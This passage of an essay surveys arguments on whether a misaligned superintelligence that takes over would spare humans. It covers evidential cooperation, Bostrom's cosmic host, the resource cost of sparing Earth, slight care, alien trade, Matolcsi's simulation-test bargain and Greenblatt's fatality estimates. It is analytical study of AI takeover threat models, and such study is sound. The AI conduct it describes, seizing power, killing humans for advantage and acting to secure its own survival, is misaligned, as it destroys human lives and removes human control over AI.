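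The correlation between any two agents can be very weak. If one person's decision to cooperate raised the chance of cooperation by one in a million for each of a trillion strangers, it would be evidence for a million extra cooperators. The agents also don't have to check whether others are cooperating. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of common objections with replies, contrasts this with classic acausal trade, in which each party usually wants to verify that the other is cooperating.

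Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the idea as a bargaining problem between types of agent, where a type is a set of values together with a situation. With two types, a compromise benefits an agent if:

*p × gain from the other type's help > (1 − p) × loss from her own type's concessions*

Here *p* is the probability, given her own type, that a distant agent belongs to the other type. Her own region hardly affects the calculation, because there are so many others. The calculation still includes concessions by her type, because if she compromises, agents like her elsewhere probably do too.

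Treutlein finds that in a square-root example the gains fall roughly with the square of *p*. For the gardens and concert halls, the best symmetrical deals work out as follows:

| Chance that a distant agent is of the other type (*p*) | Share each side gives to the other's goal | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

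With logarithmic returns, where each extra galaxy loses its value faster, the gains shrink more slowly.

The parties also have to settle on the same deal without discussing it. Treutlein shows that unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, some party could do better without making any other worse off. He suggests that they might independently settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. But these gains depend on what each party would have done without a deal, which is unclear. A smaller group can also sometimes do better by leaving the general deal and making its own, so the parties would have to guess which group to join.

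People who accepted all this might campaign less for their own values, since campaigning would be evidence that people with opposing values were campaigning too. Treutlein adds that if the possible gains are vast, it becomes more important for AI systems to share the views on decision theory that humans would reach on reflection. He also warns that promoting the idea could make other risks from AI worse. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) begins a series of posts on other possible implications, including for AI. To cooperate with distant misaligned AIs in this way, a person's choices would have to be evidence about the AIs' choices, which is harder to believe than a correlation between two humans.

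### Four premises and their critics

Evidential cooperation needs a very large universe, correlated choices, some knowledge of what others value, and gains from compromise.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) points out that the universe is infinite if it is flat or open, similar everywhere, and doesn't wrap around on itself. Nobody can see far enough to confirm that ours meets these conditions. A finite universe might contain other civilisations but none whose choices closely match ours. In an infinite universe, if infinitely many agents cooperate whatever we do, another million don't increase the total, so an evidential reasoner needs some way to compare infinite sums.

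Causal decision theorists accept that choices may be correlated but deny that this gives anyone a reason to cooperate, because we have no control over what happens beyond the affectable universe.

Defenders of cooperation often reply that people who reason as they do end up better off. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a game with two transparent boxes. A predictor puts $1,000 in the first, and puts $1 million in the second only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind. Most players who take both boxes get $1,000, while almost all who take only the second get $1 million. The essay still calls it rational to take both, because a player who can see what is in the boxes is certain to get $1,000 more that way. On this view, the predictor is just rewarding irrational people.

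Another objection comes from DiGiovanni (2025), who argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents' decisions may be much more closely correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. This would reduce *p* in Treutlein's model. If a person's choice is evidence about 99 agents who share her values for every one who doesn't, *p* is 1 per cent and the gain in the table almost disappears. This seems more damaging than the causal theorist's objection, because even people who accept evidential reasoning would have little reason to cooperate.

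Agents also have to guess what strangers want. Any civilisation that evolved probably cares about survival and avoiding injury, but it would be much harder to guess its art or religion, or the goals of an AI that had replaced it. If an agent guesses wrong, it uses resources on something nobody wants.

Parties that can predict one another in detail also risk a commitment race. One party might commit early to demanding 80 of 100 units, expecting the other to foresee this and settle for 20. If both do this, they cannot reach a deal. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* doubts that this concept makes much sense for the weaker kind of cooperation it describes. One possible reason is that an agent who rushes to make a harsh demand learns that others who reason the same way have made harsh demands too.

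The fourth premise fails for many goals. If an agent values each additional galaxy equally, and *p* is below a half, swapping galaxies with the other type leaves the agent worse off. Such an agent could still gain by providing something that takes few resources to make in its own region and many elsewhere. Treutlein also assumes that each agent's value is the sum of what different regions contribute, which suits someone who wants to maximise total happiness but not someone who cares about the average.

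Even if all four premises hold, a powerful AI may not reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can score well by its own standard without helping the agents that follow it gain more resources. So competition between AIs wouldn't necessarily favour evidential reasoning.

### The cosmic host

In his unfinished draft, Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the rules that powerful civilisations might share. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be superintelligences, galaxy-spanning civilisations, beings who run our world as a simulation, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, since any one of several possibilities would be enough.

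Bostrom suggests that the host could influence regions it can't reach. If people on Earth, or an AI they build, care about something the host controls, the host can treat that thing well or badly depending on how it predicts they will behave. This gives them a reason to do what the host would like. Members of the host might coordinate with one another in the same way, which could produce a set of cosmic norms. He compares humanity to a guest in someone's house, who has moral and practical reasons to follow the house rules. He would therefore like people to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates and doesn't insist at all costs on its makers' values.

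Bostrom expects the host to care more about how cooperative an AI is than about whether it is aligned with humans. How cooperative it is depends partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Human goals seem fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather be certain of getting one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of getting 100. If misaligned AIs tend to want everything, the host has a reason to hope that alignment succeeds. But if failures of alignment produced the same goal everywhere, and the host consisted mostly of AIs with that goal, it might prefer that humans fail too. Bostrom adds that giving an AI easily satisfied goals may be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes.

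Nobody has heard from a cosmic host, so we can only guess at its norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand, and whether different minds would come to think alike. Bostrom doesn't name any norm that would protect the people who built an AI. An AI that wanted to please the host would first have to work out whether the host cared about humans.

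### What it would cost to spare the Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence with no interest in humans would kill them. It would surround the Sun with collectors, which would freeze the Earth. It could also burn living things for fuel, and it would have a reason to stop humans from building another superintelligence that might compete with it.

In a comment on the essay, Christiano replied that the AI would gain very little by killing humans, and guessed that it would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He considers pollution from rapid industrial growth a greater danger to humans than the loss of sunlight. He thinks the main drawback for the AI of keeping humans alive would be slower growth, which would delay it by about a month. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) similarly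 estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

Using Ord's figures for the reachable universe and treating all stars as equal, we can compare these delays with the sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

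| What the AI gives up | Share of all reachable resources |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | less than 1 part in 10³⁰ |
| The whole Sun | 1 part in 10²¹ to 10²³ |
| A month's delay | 1 part in 60 billion |
| A year's delay | 1 part in 5 billion |
| A year's delay with neighbours 500 million light years away | 1 part in 170 million |

The expansion of space puts roughly three galaxies out of reach each year, so a month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy. That is at least ten billion times as much as it would lose by giving up the Sun.

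The AI could save humans with fewer resources if it didn't preserve their surroundings. Greenblatt notes that it might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which would use perhaps a trillionth of its resources or less.

### If the AI cares slightly about humans

An AI wouldn't necessarily spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky points out that Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, wouldn't hand a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. The AI needs some motive for sparing humans, and many people expect it to have at least a weak one.

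Christiano argues that humans already act on such motives. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild places or honouring gods that most others don't believe in. He suspects that most minds, including AIs, have messy collections of preferences. An AI trained among humans could easily have some preference about them, and protecting them would take such a small share of its resources that even a faint preference could be enough.

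One reader of Greenblatt's essay objected that a slight preference doesn't lead to a slight share of resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her money on apples. Likewise, an AI that wants as many squiggles as possible but also cares a little about humans would spare them only if it valued their survival more than the squiggles it could make from a quarter of a galaxy. A quarter of a galaxy contains billions of stars, though it may be a tiny fraction of everything the AI owns.

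Greenblatt answered that "slight care" meant being willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. Most people would leave an alien planet alone even if destroying it would gain them a galaxy, and he thinks an AI might well be similar. But the reader had asked why a weak preference should take that form, and his answer relies mostly on human examples.

The form of the AI's main goal also matters. If the value it places on squiggles levels off, so that *x* galaxies of them are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), then an AI with 20 billion galaxies lowers its score by less than one part in 10²¹ when it loses a quarter of one. Almost any concern for humans would outweigh that loss.

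Soares doubts that an AI that cared slightly about humans would help the people who now exist. In his discussion with Christiano, he suggested that humans who preserved nature might redesign it to their own taste, for example by removing the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might similarly build an improved imitation and discard the originals. In reply to Greenblatt, Soares wrote that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that people as they are would probably not satisfy those preferences best.

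Nobody can test either view on a superintelligence. Christiano's main evidence comes from a single species, and kindness is only one of many ways to be interested in weaker creatures. Even so, Soares's view requires almost every such AI to lack the right kind of concern, while Christiano claims only that many would have it.

An AI that cared about humans could also decide that it would lose too much by waiting. Christiano thinks humanity's most likely cause of death after a takeover would be conflict between powerful AIs, because growing a few days faster than a rival could win one of them a much larger share of everything. The table shows what an AI without rivals would lose by delaying, so it doesn't apply to such a race. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay, and that an AI might never get round to something it cared about so little.

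### If aliens would pay for humans

Soares considers it plausible that an AI with no interest in humans would scan people's brains before killing them, store the data, and trade it to any aliens it later met for something it does value. A few interested buyers among many civilisations would be enough, even if the average alien didn't care about humans.

Greenblatt counts such trade among the reasons an AI might keep people alive. Soares thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to a narrow possibility, and points out that most versions of it involve something people would ordinarily call death. The aliens might wake a stored person in a zoo billions of years later, alter her mind before waking her, or buy several copies of her. Soares accepts that some people expect this to happen, but he doesn't think warnings about AI need to mention it.

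The AI has a stronger reason to save scans of people than to leave people alive, because a scan takes up little room and doesn't require a habitable Earth. Aliens who wanted humans to go on living in human cities would have to offer more.

### If worlds that solve alignment insure the others

Soares argued in another 2022 essay that an AI that cooperates with agents it can't affect would do so to get more of what it wants, such as squiggles, and that people mistake this motive for friendliness. The AI would owe nothing to people who released it by accident, because they would have released it whatever it later did. To make a real bargain with an AI before releasing it, people would have to read its code well enough to tell whether it would keep its word. Soares thinks that anyone who could do that could probably build an aligned AI instead.

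In another possible bargain, civilisations that solve alignment could offer resources to misaligned AIs elsewhere in exchange for sparing the people who built them. This wouldn't depend on the people who failed, and it would work like insurance taken out before anyone knows who will need it. Christiano thinks humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe for their own survival.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) describes how people could reward a misaligned AI for sparing humans. People who solved alignment would run many simulations of societies on the verge of building superintelligence. In some of these, a misaligned AI would take over. It would pass the test if it stopped anyone from building a rival AI, otherwise left humans unharmed, changed its own code so that it could never harm them, and let them live freely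 on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passed would get ten real planets from the simulators, while one that failed would get at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI that had taken over the real Earth couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. Suppose it gives a probability *p* to being in a simulation, and sparing humans costs it one planet if the world is real. Sparing them is worthwhile if:

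*10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)*

This holds when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Matolcsi thinks the AI should consider it more likely than not that it is in a simulation, because successful civilisations could run many such tests. The AI would have to change its code early, before it became clever enough to tell a simulation from reality.

Matolcsi accepts that this is a form of acausal trade, and that someone has to pay for it. If *s* is the share of civilisations that succeed at alignment and *f* the share that fail, each success must pay out more than:

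*f/s × cost of sparing one Earth*

If one civilisation in four succeeds, each success has to compensate for three failures. If the loss is one planet per failure, the compensation is just over three planets. But if sparing Earth means a month's delay, the compensation rises to three quarters of a galaxy. Ten planets would then be far too small a reward, although three quarters of a galaxy is only about one part in 27 billion of what a successful humanity could hold.

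Soares's main objection concerns the ratio *f*/*s*. A person who thinks alignment has a 20 per cent chance of success may be expressing her own ignorance, and shouldn't assume that 20 per cent of worlds like hers succeed. The outcome may already be practically settled in nearly all of them. In his example, success would require 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. There would then be about 4 × 10²² failures for every success, and a successful civilisation that gave away everything it had could barely provide one star for each failure.

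Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He also argues that the relevant chance of success is the one that worlds like ours had 200 years ago, rather than the one humanity has today. Those worlds may have had many different futures, and the successful ones could trade to protect humans in the others.

Soares also objected that the successful civilisations wouldn't know what to offer, since misaligned AIs could want almost anything. In Matolcsi's scheme they don't need to know, because they would give the AI planets to use as it chose, within limits such as a ban on torture. A more serious difficulty is that even a young AI might notice details that simulators, guessing at histories they never saw, would almost never reproduce. If it could tell that its world was real, the offer would have no effect on it.

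Successful civilisations might also prefer to spend the resources on themselves. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi replies that the whole civilisation needn't agree, because a few people who wanted to save others could use their own share of the resources. He says he intends to do this himself.

A scheme that punished AIs for killing humans would be a threat, and Soares expects a capable AI to ignore threats. Matolcsi's simulators instead offer a reward. By the standards of most goals, an AI that refuses the reward is no worse off than if the simulators had never created it.

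Christiano thinks evidential cooperation could also give an AI a very small concern for whatever matters greatly to evolved civilisations. In the square-root example, an AI would give humans one part in 60 billion of its resources if only about four in a million of the agents correlated with it wanted this. But this result depends mostly on the square root, which makes the first bit of matter spent on a new goal enormously valuable. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would give humans nothing in the same situation. Soares says evidential cooperation has looked like nonsense to him whenever he has examined it closely.

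### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50 per cent of people will die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He counts it as death if an AI changes people against their will so much that they become someone else, but not if it runs them as computer programs with their consent. His estimate combines three causes:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction |
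|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes Earth unliveable | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% |
| Killing people helps the AI to take or keep power | 5%, if industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction |

If humans avoid extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of them to die anyway, many during the takeover. A weak AI might have to kill more people than a strong one to be sure of winning, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many.

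The motives for sparing humans mainly affect the first row. Greenblatt thinks it 85 per cent likely that an AI would have at least a slight motive, whether from its own preferences or from some kind of trade. After allowing for AIs that care a great deal, he puts the chance that this motive would not be enough at 15 per cent. The chance that an AI would have a motive and that it would be enough is therefore about 72 per cent (0.85 × 0.85). If the chance of at least a slight motive were only 20 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the result would fall to 17 per cent, and industrial growth would probably kill most people in more than 80 per cent of takeovers.

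So the estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent, and Greenblatt says he ran out of time to discuss the reasons for it in detail. He calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Christiano separately reached a similar view, that an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. Their agreement is weak evidence, because both rely on many of the same arguments about slight care and acausal trade.

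### Saving people and saving the galaxies

Soares and Greenblatt agree that a misaligned AI would ruin most of the future even if it spared everyone now alive. Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether humans would end up dead, in a zoo, or on a spare asteroid, because he cares far more about losing the rest of the universe.

One commenter told Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if death isn't nearly certain, telling the public that it is would frighten people into supporting a cause they might otherwise care about less. Greenblatt doubts that the difference between a 25 and a 90 per cent death rate should change what most people do, since both are reasons to prevent a takeover.

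Matolcsi admits that his insurance scheme is a bad deal for someone who wants to fill as many planets as possible with good lives, because a successful humanity gives up more planets than the scheme saves. He supports it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

Matolcsi would ask for much more than the Earth from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. The AI would have to build a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power to it, keeping only some protection for itself. In the simulations, an AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that only spared humans would have a 50 per cent chance, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25 per cent chance. An AI that cared only about surviving would have a strong reason to give up the galaxies if it expected to be in a simulation and knew how to align its successor.

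In the other versions, the AI keeps nearly everything. Even if it left humans the whole solar system, they would have at most one star in 10²¹. For someone who values each flourishing star system as much as the last, such a bargain would barely reduce the loss from a takeover. But if value levels off after the first few star systems, a bargain that saved the people on Earth could also save much of the future's value, as long as they were free to live well.
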